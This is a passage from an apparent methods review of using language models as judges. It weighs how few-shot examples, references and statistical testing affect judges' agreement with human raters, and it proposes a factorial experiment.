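In 2023, Zheng and colleagues also tried few-shot examples on the 80 pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers that had revealed GPT-4's position bias. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs without examples and on 77.5% with three examples.

The researchers warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy, and they weren't sure whether the examples would introduce new biases. They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default.

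A short calculation shows why the warning matters. Suppose people prefer one answer in every pair and the judge never declares a tie. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, and *s* the share of those verdicts that match the human ones. On the remaining pairs the judge picks each answer once, so it is right half the time:

> accuracy = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) / 2

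With *c* = 0.65 and *s* = 0.80, accuracy is 0.695. If *c* rises to 0.775 and the judge is right on 80% of the newly consistent pairs, accuracy rises to 0.733. If it is right on half of them, accuracy stays at 0.695, and if it is right on fewer than half, accuracy falls. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but could be wrong most of the time.

Ties also make the 2023 result harder to interpret. Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, and one of the three examples showed a tie. GPT-4 may have learned from the examples to declare more ties, which would make its verdicts more consistent without helping it find the better answer.

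### One example was nearly enough for Mistral

LINKAGE, which places each candidate in a graded reference list, provides a direct test of agreement. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran it on Mistral 7B with different numbers of few-shot examples. These are the Spearman correlations with human grades:

| Few-shot examples | TREC-DL | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.354 | 0.310 |
| One | 0.466 | 0.418 |
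| Three | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| Five | 0.473 | 0.393 |

The first example added about 0.11 on both datasets, and further examples added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that too many examples do harm because Mistral struggles with the longer input. That fits the results on ANTIQUE, where rho fell by 0.025 between one example and five, but not those on TREC-DL, where Kendall's tau was highest with five.

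The size of the gain on ANTIQUE is also uncertain. The gain from five examples would be only 0.014 if measured against the zero-shot rho of 0.379 in the study's main test.

The benefit for Mistral is nevertheless well supported, because it appeared in every comparison. Three examples raised rho by 0.005 to 0.09 on both datasets for all four mixes of grades tested in the reference list. Few-shot examples added 0.06 to 0.11 when language models wrote the lists.

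GPT-3.5 gained much less in the main test, 0.014 on ANTIQUE and 0.001 on TREC-DL. Yang and colleagues think the model already understood the instructions. The results for Mistral also support this explanation, since one example can show what the task is but can hardly convey how hundreds of people grade. The task, finding an answer's place in a list, is unusual, and Mistral 7B was a weak model even then. If this explanation is right, few-shot examples should matter less as judges get better at following instructions.

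### Judges that copy the examples

In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) gave GPT-3.5 three examples of judging, along with reference answers, and had it judge Mistral 7B's answers to factual questions. They report that the examples raised macro-F1 by about 2%, which averages the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers so that the rarer kind counts equally. They don't publish the underlying scores, so it is unclear whether the gain exceeds chance variation. There was also little room for improvement, since GPT-3.5's macro-F1 on Mistral's answers was already between 0.86 and 0.95 on four of the five question sets in their main tests, which used no examples.

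The examples also made the GPT-3.5 judge rigid on questions that require combining facts from several documents. It kept following the structure of the examples even when a case needed different reasoning.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhao (2024) describe this copying in more detail in *TALEC*. At ByteDance, they used versions of GPT-4 to check texts about cars against the company's own criteria, such as whether an answer is repetitive or refuses to respond. Each example contained a written explanation followed by a verdict. GPT-4 copied the examples' wording as well as their standard of judgment. If the explanations for one verdict tended to include "however" near the start, GPT-4 picked up the pattern, committed to a verdict in its first few words and then wrote reasons to match.

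They responded by giving the examples for both verdicts the same format and keeping words like "but" and "however" out of the first half. On the test data, this raised rho from 0.57 to 0.68 for generated titles and by about 0.01 to 0.02 for two other tasks. For detailed questions about cars, rho fell from 0.55 to 0.48, although they wrote that every task improved.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhao suspect that examples help little on those car questions because a factual error can be anywhere in a long answer. A uniform format may even discourage the judge from looking for it.

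### Combining verdicts with and without examples

Their remedy was to have GPT-4 judge each answer twice, once with the examples and once without. A third call received the instructions, the examples and both judgments, and gave the final verdict. The test results, as Spearman's rho, were:

| Task | With examples only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of comments | 0.969 | 0.949 |
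| Detailed questions about cars | 0.506 | 0.709 |
| Questions about search results | 0.849 | 0.944 |
| Titles for articles | 0.901 | 0.921 |

The combination helped most on the car questions, where examples alone had worked worst. The published rates imply that this test had 137 answers, 11 of them incorrect. With examples only, GPT-4 flagged 30 answers as incorrect, and 5 of them were. With the combined method, it flagged 16, and 7 were incorrect. False alarms fell from 25 to 9, though the small number of incorrect answers makes the comparison less certain.

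It is less clear that the zero-shot verdict caused the improvement, because the combined method uses three calls instead of one, and a judge that reviewed two few-shot verdicts might have improved as well. The study also doesn't report GPT-4's results with the zero-shot prompt alone, so we can't tell whether the examples helped on those questions.

*TALEC* also illustrates the problem of length. One example of a generated article could take 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and each criterion needed several examples. With all the criteria and examples in one prompt, rho on the four tasks was between 0.29 and 0.47. With a separate call for each criterion and only the examples for that criterion, it was between 0.51 and 0.97, at about ten times the cost. The separate prompts were shorter, but the model also had an easier question to answer in each one, so some of the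 improvement probably had nothing to do with length.

### Examples without reasons

The examples in TALEC spelled out their reasoning, and GPT-4 copied it too closely. Leaving the reasoning out can cause a different problem. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, gave models five solved cases that showed only the answer. Accuracy fell for every open model and for both versions of a frontier model. *MedUPS* attributes this to reasoning models writing less before answering when the examples show only answers. The loss was largest for the models that normally reason the most. The study did not test examples that included reasoning.

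Diagnosis is a different task from judging, but many few-shot judging prompts have the same form, with a case followed by a bare score. Some evidence also suggests that judges do worse when they don't explain their verdicts. When Badshah and Sajjad told GPT-3.5 to return only a verdict, its kappa with human annotators dropped from 0.95 to 0.72. An example that ends in a bare score could have a similar effect, especially if the instructions don't separately ask for reasons.

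### Examples that change how strict a judge is

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by adding only four examples to the same detailed instructions. The judges decided whether chatbots' answers were compatible with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether a state should accept a prisoner on death row as a volunteer for medical experiments. ChatGPT answered yes because the prisoner consents, but the experts marked this as a violation because consent has no legal force in that situation.

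Two of the examples were compatible answers and two were violations, with one clear case and one borderline case of each. Compatible answers and violations alternated so that the order would favor neither. The table compares the judges with and without the examples. The kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Compatible answers wrongly flagged | Violations missed | Kappa with experts |
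|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 252 to 215 | 112 to 129 | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 to 145 | 198 to 206 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 153 to 135 | 229 to 258 | 0.74 to 0.73 |
| Fanar 27B | 16 to 48 | 318 to 224 | 0.34 to 0.51 |

The first three judges became more lenient, flagging fewer compatible answers but missing more violations. Their agreement with the experts barely changed. The study's text describes marginal gains for all three, but Grok got slightly worse.

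Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, became stricter with examples and improved a good deal, missing 55% of the violations instead of 74%. Its safety filter blocked about a third of the 3,356 cases, and the number it judged differed slightly between the two prompts, so its results are less certain than those of the other models.

Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict each judge was and did little to improve its ability to detect violations. The table supports this. A change in strictness can still reduce the total number of errors if a judge was too strict or too lenient before. With the examples, for instance, Gemini wrongly flagged 50 fewer answers and missed only 8 more violations. Fanar had the most room for improvement because it had been far too lenient.

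They also looked at 711 answers that the experts had labeled as only partly compatible. They scored each judge by subtracting the percentage of these answers it called violations from the percentage it called compatible. The examples moved this score from −24.6 to −17.9 for GPT-4o-mini, from −10.0 to −6.6 for Gemini and from +81.6 to +52.2 for Fanar. Raad and colleagues interpreted this as examples moderating the extremes, but Grok's score moved away from zero, from +5.8 to +17.3. The order of the four judges stayed the same, so the choice of model affected strictness more than the examples did.

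The examples also made the judges agree more with each other. Kappa between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while their kappas with the experts rose by only 0.01 and 0.03. As with shared references, higher agreement between judges is weak evidence of better judging.

### When examples made agreement worse

Examples had no such benefit in Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. Counterspeech is a reply that argues against a hateful message. Experts had rated such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. The judges were 12 open-weight models, the newest of them from early 2025, and they returned only a score or a preference. These are the average kappas with the experts:

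| What the judge did | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one reply | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Compared two replies to the same message | 0.073 | 0.054 |
| Compared two replies to different messages | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Few-shot prompting scored lower in all three formats, but only the difference in the second row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.012). All the averages are close to zero, so these judges could hardly do the task with either prompt. The study is therefore better evidence that examples can't make a poor judge reliable than that they harm a good one.

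Four of the 12 models gave the lowest score to every reply in 47 of their 48 settings. The few-shot settings included an example of every possible score, so showing a judge the whole scale doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it.

The examples may have suggested the wrong mix of verdicts. For coherence, the examples covered each score from 1 to 5 once, but the experts had given 95% of the tested replies a 1 or a 2 and none a 5. For pairs, the three examples showed a win for the first reply, a win for the second and a tie, but about half of the pairs of replies to the same message were ties. An even spread shows the judge what each verdict looks like but misrepresents how often it occurs. Language models also wrote the replies in the examples, while people wrote all the replies in the test. Alali and colleagues mention that this difference in style could have affected the results, but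 they did not test either explanation.

The averages hide some large changes in both directions. Qwen 2.5 72B, judging coherence with a few-shot prompt, had the best result for scoring single replies. Its kappa, weighted by the size of each error, rose from 0.171 to 0.191, but its rho fell from 0.421 to 0.359. With the examples, its scores were closer to the experts' but ranked the replies less accurately.

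Whether examples help also depends on the judging format. When Mixtral 8×7B compared two replies to the same message for coherence, examples lowered its kappa from 0.207 to 0.074. When it scored each reply separately and the researchers inferred its preferences from those scores, examples raised its kappa from 0.305 to 0.343.

### How many examples, and which ones

*LINKAGE* tried up to five examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, tried up to 15 randomly chosen examples on five datasets. Its test statistic usually changed little after the first three to five examples, and only four results changed with more than five, so the main experiments used five.

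Five examples may not be enough for a new task. On the SOMOS dataset, two of the three Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples, and results on another dataset, EPIC, were generally more sensitive to the number of examples. Models that can read hundreds of pages at once could also take far more than 15, and these results don't show what several hundred marked examples would do. Besides explaining the task, which a few examples can do, a large set might convey a standard that the raters themselves can't fully describe.

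Evaluators can use the same examples for every candidate, draw them at random, or retrieve the ones that most resemble the current candidate. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, retrieved examples nearly always beat random ones, but the examples were marked answers to the candidate's own question and also served as references. When examples come from other questions, similar wording may have little to do with what makes the candidate good or bad. Alali and colleagues picked examples about the same targeted group as the candidate, such as immigrants or women, and the judges still didn't improve.

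Researchers who used fixed sets disagreed about what makes a good example. Vaugrante and Hagendorff preferred clear cases, where human raters agreed and their average rating was close to a point on the scale. Raad and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. Clear cases may help more when the judge misunderstands what a score means, and borderline cases when it misplaces the boundary between verdicts. Neither study compared its selection method with another.

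Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, tested Cohere's Command A as a judge with zero, two, four and eight "examples" and got the best results with eight. These were randomly chosen answers to the question the candidate had answered, shown without scores, and the prompt told the judge not to treat them as ideal. Jain and Chopra distinguish this from few-shot prompting, and by this report's definitions the answers are unordered references. The target scores were the quality levels, from 1 to 5, at which another model had been told to write, not human ratings. The result may show that seeing a range of answers helps a judge recognise those levels, but it is not evidence about few-shot examples or agreement with human raters.

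### Judges from 2026

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten much newer judges. When these judges rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, the researchers compared the ratings with the average rating from 10 to 15 people. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for scores on a scale.

For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, and the average error in the judges' overall level fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964, so the judges had almost no room to improve. A fuller description of the standard helped more on toxicity, where people also agreed less with each other.

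Because the longer prompts also contain fuller instructions, the examples may have produced all of the gain in toxicity ratings or none of it.

In the other task, judging answers to very hard exam questions, the longer prompts rarely affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%. However, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer dropped by 28.9 percentage points. This amounts to only roughly six answers for an average judge, who made about 21 errors on the 600 questions. Still, it resembles the human rights results, in which the judges' strictness changed more than their accuracy.

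These are the most relevant results for current judges, and they suggest that a strong model with clear instructions gains little from examples when the task is easy to describe. The evidence is weaker for open questions, because rating a sentence for toxicity and checking an answer against a verified solution are narrower tasks than deciding which of two pieces of advice is better.

### Keeping the examples out of the test

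A judge that finds a test item among its examples has already seen the human verdict on it and can simply repeat it. Suppose the judge is right on a share *a* of new items, and *k* of the *n* test items are also in its prompt. If it copies those *k* verdicts, its measured accuracy is:

> *a* + (*k* / *n*) × (1 − *a*)

Raad and colleagues removed the four examples from the *UDHRBench* test, although four among more than 3,000 cases would have made no visible difference. Tests against human verdicts are often much smaller because the verdicts are expensive. In a 50-item test with a true accuracy of 70%, leaving in five items that were also used as examples would raise the measured accuracy to 73%, and leaving in 15 would raise it to 79%. In a study of how many examples to use, more examples would then seem to help even if the judge had learned nothing from them.

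To measure the effect of examples alone, an evaluator has to keep every answer to the example questions out of the test, not just the answers used as examples. Most tests contain several answers to each question, and an example that explains why one answer is wrong may reveal the right one, which then works as a reference for judging the others. Retrieval needs particular care, because a search for the most similar marked answer will find the candidate itself if it is in the collection.

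Evaluators can also fit the examples to the test without putting test items in the prompt. Someone who tries twenty sets of examples and reports the best result has partly selected for luck. Zhang, Yuan and Zhao guarded against this by dividing their data into three parts. They took examples from the first, revised them according to the results on the second, and measured the final agreement on the third. Only the results on the third part are a fair estimate for new answers. For the detailed car questions, the combined method had a rho of 0.86 on the second part and 0.71 on the third. Some of that drop may be chance, since rho rose from 0.86 to 0.94 for the questions about search results.

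*LINKAGE* omits the few-shot examples from the prompts it prints, so the printed prompts don't show whether the examples overlap with the test questions. But overlap could not explain Mistral's improvement. One example raised its average rho by 0.112. If that example had come from one of the 55 TREC-DL questions, and Mistral had then ranked every answer to that question perfectly, the average would have risen by only about (1 − 0.354) / 55 = 0.012.

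## When is a reported gain in agreement real?

Some of the gains in earlier sections are tiny. In the 2024 tests of LINKAGE on TREC-DL, few-shot examples raised Mistral's average rho by 0.12 and GPT-3.5's by 0.001. A different set of questions would have changed both figures somewhat, even with the same judges and prompts. A gain is convincing only if it is clearly larger than this variation.

### The number of questions

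Suppose a study tests a prompt with references and one without on the same 55 questions, the number in TREC-DL. For each question, the researchers calculate rho under both prompts and subtract one from the other. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average gain is then:

> 0.3 / √55 = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. With a standard error of 0.04, a measured gain of 0.01 has an interval from −0.07 to 0.09. This means the prompt may help, do harm or make no difference. A gain of 0.12 is three standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. The 0.3 is only an assumption, but halving it would still give a standard error of 0.02, twice the gain of 0.01.

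| Questions | Standard error | Gain the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Detecting a gain of 0.01 this reliably would take about 7,000 questions.

Using the same questions for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are hard to judge under any prompt, and subtracting one prompt's rho from the other's on each question removes part of that variation. Suppose the rhos under each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.3, so with 55 questions the standard error of the mean difference is 0.040. With a separate set of 55 questions for each prompt, it would be 0.057.

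*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a large measured gain can be too uncertain to trust. When judges scored how well 250 answers followed 50 instructions, adding three few-shot examples raised tau from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 70B. Neither gain was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. The study also tested judges on essays from a collection of more than 21,000. On one essay task, cutting the examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau by only 0.008, a change that was statistically significant but may be too small to matter.

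### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a standard deviation. For two prompts and 55 questions, it works as follows:

1. Run both prompts on the same questions and candidate answers.
2. Calculate rho for each question under each prompt, and subtract to get 55 differences.
3. Draw 55 questions at random from the 55, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times, and about a third won't appear at all.
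4. Average the differences for the drawn questions. Each question keeps its results from both prompts, which is why the method is called paired.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form the 95% interval.

If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown a gain. The same procedure works for kappa, pooled correlations and system rankings, with the statistic recalculated on each draw.

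Each resampling draw should take a whole question with all its answers. Answers to one question share references and often difficulties, so treating them as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Resampling questions shows how the result might change with new questions, but not with new models writing the answers. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how much this matters. They split collections of summaries in half, calculated a 95% interval for the correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half, which had different articles and systems. For the ranking of systems in one collection, the interval contained the other half's correlation 68% of the time when they resampled only articles, 80% when they resampled only systems, and 94%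 when they resampled both.

The intervals from resampling both systems and articles could be very wide. With 16 systems and 100 articles, the interval for tau between a version of ROUGE and human judgments ran from −0.09 to 0.84. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that agreement on Thai bar exam essays, measured by alpha, was 0.39 higher within a panel of LLM judges than within a panel of human examiners, but with only 15 items the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.76.

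Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend a permutation test for deciding whether two methods differ at all. To compare two prompts, the test puts their scores on a common scale, randomly swaps the two scores for about half of the answers, and recalculates the gain. After many repetitions, the *p*-value is the share of shuffles with a larger gain than the one originally observed. In their simulation, this test detected real differences more often than the paired bootstrap did.

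### Other sources of variation

A narrow interval across questions can still leave out other kinds of luck:

| Source of variation | How to control it |
|---|---|
| Sampled references | Draw them separately for each question, or repeat the test with new draws |
| Sampled few-shot examples | Use several sets and report the average and the spread |
| Prompt wording | Test several wordings that ask for the same thing |
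| Order of answers | Swap or shuffle them |
| Randomness in the judge's output | Judge some of the answers several times |
| Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results | Choose on one set of questions and measure on another |

If a study draws a separate reference list for each question, lucky and unlucky lists partly cancel out, and the bootstrap accounts for the remaining variation. When GPT-3.5 used LINKAGE, redrawing the lists could still change which method ranked first. Few-shot examples, however, are usually the same for every question, so a lucky set raises agreement across the whole test, and resampling questions can't reveal it.

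With *n* questions and *m* sets of examples, each tested on all the questions, the standard error of the average gain is roughly:

> √(*s*² / *n* + *e*² / *m*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation across questions and *e* is the standard deviation across sets of examples. Suppose *s* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.03. With 500 questions and one set, the standard error is 0.033. Increasing the number of questions to 5,000 lowers it only to 0.030. Using five sets with the original 500 questions lowers it to 0.019.

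Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how much examples can change acceptance rates. Llama 3.1 8B compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. It accepted 55.1% of the answers without examples and 71.2% with one randomly drawn example, an apparent gain of 16 points for the system that wrote the answers. Four other draws gave rates between 53.1% and 63.6%. The average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.126). These rates don't measure agreement with people, and the model writing the answers also received the examples, so part of the variation came from the answers themselves.

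They removed that second influence by testing the judge on 200 answers that stayed the same under every prompt. Two annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers, with another LLM settling their disagreements. The judge accepted 55% to 58% when one or two of its four examples showed an accepted answer, but 86% when three did. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, and its kappa was only 0.195. Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the exact cause of the jump is less certain than its size.

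Repeating the same prompt doesn't test whether the scores depend on its wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The resulting reliability of 1.000 would have been the same whether the judge was good or bad. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs applies only to that prompt and model. It adds that a new wording must keep the same criteria, because adding a criterion changes what the judge measures.

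In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judges compare every pair of answers in both orders and with each of three rubric wordings, which gives 30 judgments per pair. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs each condition three times to estimate the random variation in the judge's output. It also shows that adding test items can't remove an error specific to one judge, just as adding questions can't remove the effect of chance in choosing one set of examples.

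Choosing the best of several prompts can produce a large apparent gain by luck alone. If ten prompts have no real effect and their measured gains have independent errors with a standard error of 0.04, the best one will show a gain of about 0.06 on average. Testing the prompts on the same questions reduces this effect because it makes their errors more alike. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that the best prompt beat the average prompt by 5 percentage points or more on some annotation tasks, and treats the best-prompt results as an optimistic upper bound.

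*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) has good safeguards against reporting a gain that isn't real. The researchers split the data into a development set (20%) and an evaluation set (80%), with no article or conversation in both. They extracted the human labels for the evaluation set only after sealing their plan. They also had the judges score a fifth of the evaluation texts three times under two of the conditions.

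### Changing the judge

A well-measured gain may still apply only to the judge that was tested. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges the same prompt and the same 4,000 user-judged comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with answers from nine systems. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

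| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Same result in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 81% |

The median kappa was 0.217. The median tau was 0.667, below the 0.8 the researchers predicted. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and the judges ordered between 2 and 15 of those pairs differently from people.

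The kappas make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers had removed human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement, and the judges tied on 12% to 22% of comparisons. Each human verdict was also just one user's vote. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.778, still below the prediction. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they give a practical reason.

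More verdicts would not have made Luna, the weakest judge, reliable. In 23 pairs of systems, people preferred one system at least 60% of the time. Luna failed to reliably identify the preferred system in 16 of these pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified it in 22 pairs from 25 verdicts, but both reached the same wrong conclusion about the remaining pair, so repeating a test with a second judge doesn't always reveal an error.

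Han and Kim used only one prompt, so they didn't measure whether the benefit of a reference or an example carries over to another judge. A judge with low agreement could still gain as much from a reference as a judge with higher agreement, since the gain is the difference between two results for the same judge. But Shi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues each found that references helped most judges and made one worse. An evaluator who changes the judge therefore has to check the prompt against human verdicts again, including when a provider replaces a model with a new version.

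### Repeatable scores that disagree with people

Checking whether a judge repeats its scores can't replace collecting human grades, though it is much cheaper. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had nine people and two small models running on a local computer score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
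| Identical score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson's *r* with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 95% interval for *r* | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama's scores were more repeatable than the other judge's, but they agreed less with people's scores and overrated the answers more. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people.

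All the answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the median answer was only 77 characters long, so the results may not hold for better answers. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is unusually high for questions that include writing and reasoning. Each question had three answers, but Tiwari resampled single answers rather than questions, so the confidence intervals are probably a little too narrow.

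Repeatability has some bearing on agreement with people. Among Han and Kim's five judges, the ones that repeated their results more often also tended to agree more. But Flash-Lite, which repeated every result, had a kappa of only 0.302.

Agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they score as humans do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but the judges' shared scoring pattern differed from the humans'. A convincing explanation doesn't show that a verdict is correct either. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges gave coherent justifications for their wrong verdicts.

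### Changing the task

The same judge can also agree well with people on one task and badly on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-judged items. On tasks with graded scores, GPT-4o had the highest average rho, 0.50, but its rho ranged from 0.17 for some translations to 0.82 for solutions to mathematics problems. On tasks with categories, its kappa averaged 0.28, but was 0.84 for choosing which of two responses followed an instruction and −0.24 for deciding whether chatbot replies were safe.

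Human disagreement explains only part of this variation. On two questions about the quality of dialogue, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.05, while individual people reached 0.58 when compared with the group's verdict. Some of the other results were lower because the researchers substituted a random verdict whenever a model gave no valid one. GPT-4o gave valid verdicts on only about a third of the medical safety items.

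They also tried four or six few-shot examples on three datasets where the judges had done badly:

| Task and measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German translation, rho | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Chinese to English translation, rho | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.16 |
| Safety of chatbot replies, kappa | 0.01 to 0.01 | −0.13 to −0.22 | −0.11 to −0.01 |

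The examples helped the smallest judge with translation but not with safety, and they made the largest judge worse at safety. A study that covered only one row or column of this table might have reached a different conclusion about few-shot examples depending on which one it covered.

Many newer judges do much better, but results still vary by task. Recent models came close to people in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 2026 tests. Changing one design choice, such as the scale or the model, shifted a judge's average rating by more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in 28% of cases for toxicity, compared with 3% for sentiment. The best model also depended on the design. GLM-5.3 came first in four toxicity designs and ninth of ten in two others.

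Han and Kim reported low kappas for open-ended requests the same year. The two studies used different measures, and one compared judges with average human ratings while the other used single votes, so the gap between their results doesn't reflect only the effect of the task. Neither study supports applying a result from a simple rating task to open questions.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

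No study has varied reference quality, the mix of good and bad answers, and few-shot examples independently with the same judges. A factorial experiment could do this by testing combinations of the three.

A test could use 500 non-factoid questions, each with eight candidate answers from current models. Three people would grade every candidate from 0 to 3 without seeing the reference answers. The researchers would write and revise their prompts on 100 of the questions, then register the analysis and run the test on the other 400.

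For every question, a model that is not a judge and did not write any of the candidate answers would draft four good references and three of decreasing quality. An expert would then correct a copy of these drafts, fixing errors in the good answers and changing any weak answer that was better or worse than intended. The corrected references would mostly keep the style and approach of the drafts.

The prompt would contain no reference, one good answer, four good answers, or a graded list of one good answer and three worse ones. The last three would each come in a draft and a corrected version, which makes seven conditions. Running each with and without four few-shot examples gives 14 prompts and five main comparisons:

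| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Having a reference | One good answer or none |
| Reference quality | Corrected or draft version of the same references |
| Number of good answers | Four good answers or one |
| List composition | Graded list or four good answers |
| Few-shot examples | Four examples or none, with the same references |

The same good answer would appear in every condition with references, and the two kinds of four-answer list would have similar lengths. The combinations would also show whether the benefits of the additions overlap, for instance whether examples help less when the judge already has a graded list.

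All 14 prompts would use the same candidates, scoring criteria, 0 to 10 scale and reasoning setting. Every prompt with references would include the same instruction for using them, with a note that a good answer may differ from them. The examples would come from other questions, contain no references, and have the same mix of human grades as the development set. Each prompt would hold one candidate, so the order of candidates couldn't matter. The researchers would shuffle the four good answers and reverse the graded list for half of the questions.

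The test would run five times, each time with a new wording and a new set of examples shared by all the prompts that use examples. This would take 14 × 3,200 × 5 = 224,000 calls per judge. Four judges, from a small open model to a frontier one, would need 896,000 calls, slightly more than Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of anchors used. Scoring 40 of the questions three times in one of the five runs would measure the randomness in the output and add about 9,000 calls per judge.

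With a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing two prompts on 400 questions would give a standard error of 0.015, not counting variation between wordings and example sets. The test could detect a gain of about 0.04, the smallest gain from graded samples in the MinosEval results for non-factoid questions. The development questions would show whether 0.3 is realistic for eight candidates or whether the test needs more questions.

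The report would give the following for each judge separately:

- the average gain in tau-a and tau-b for each comparison, with an interval that accounts for both questions and repeated runs
- the share of tied candidates and the number of questions with an undefined tau-b
- kappa and the average error, to show changes in strictness
- how well each human rater agrees with the others, calculated in the same way as for the judge
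- the results of all 14 prompts, including those that lowered agreement

Five comparisons for each of four judges make 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them would look significant even if nothing had any effect, so the analysis would also have to correct for the number of tests.
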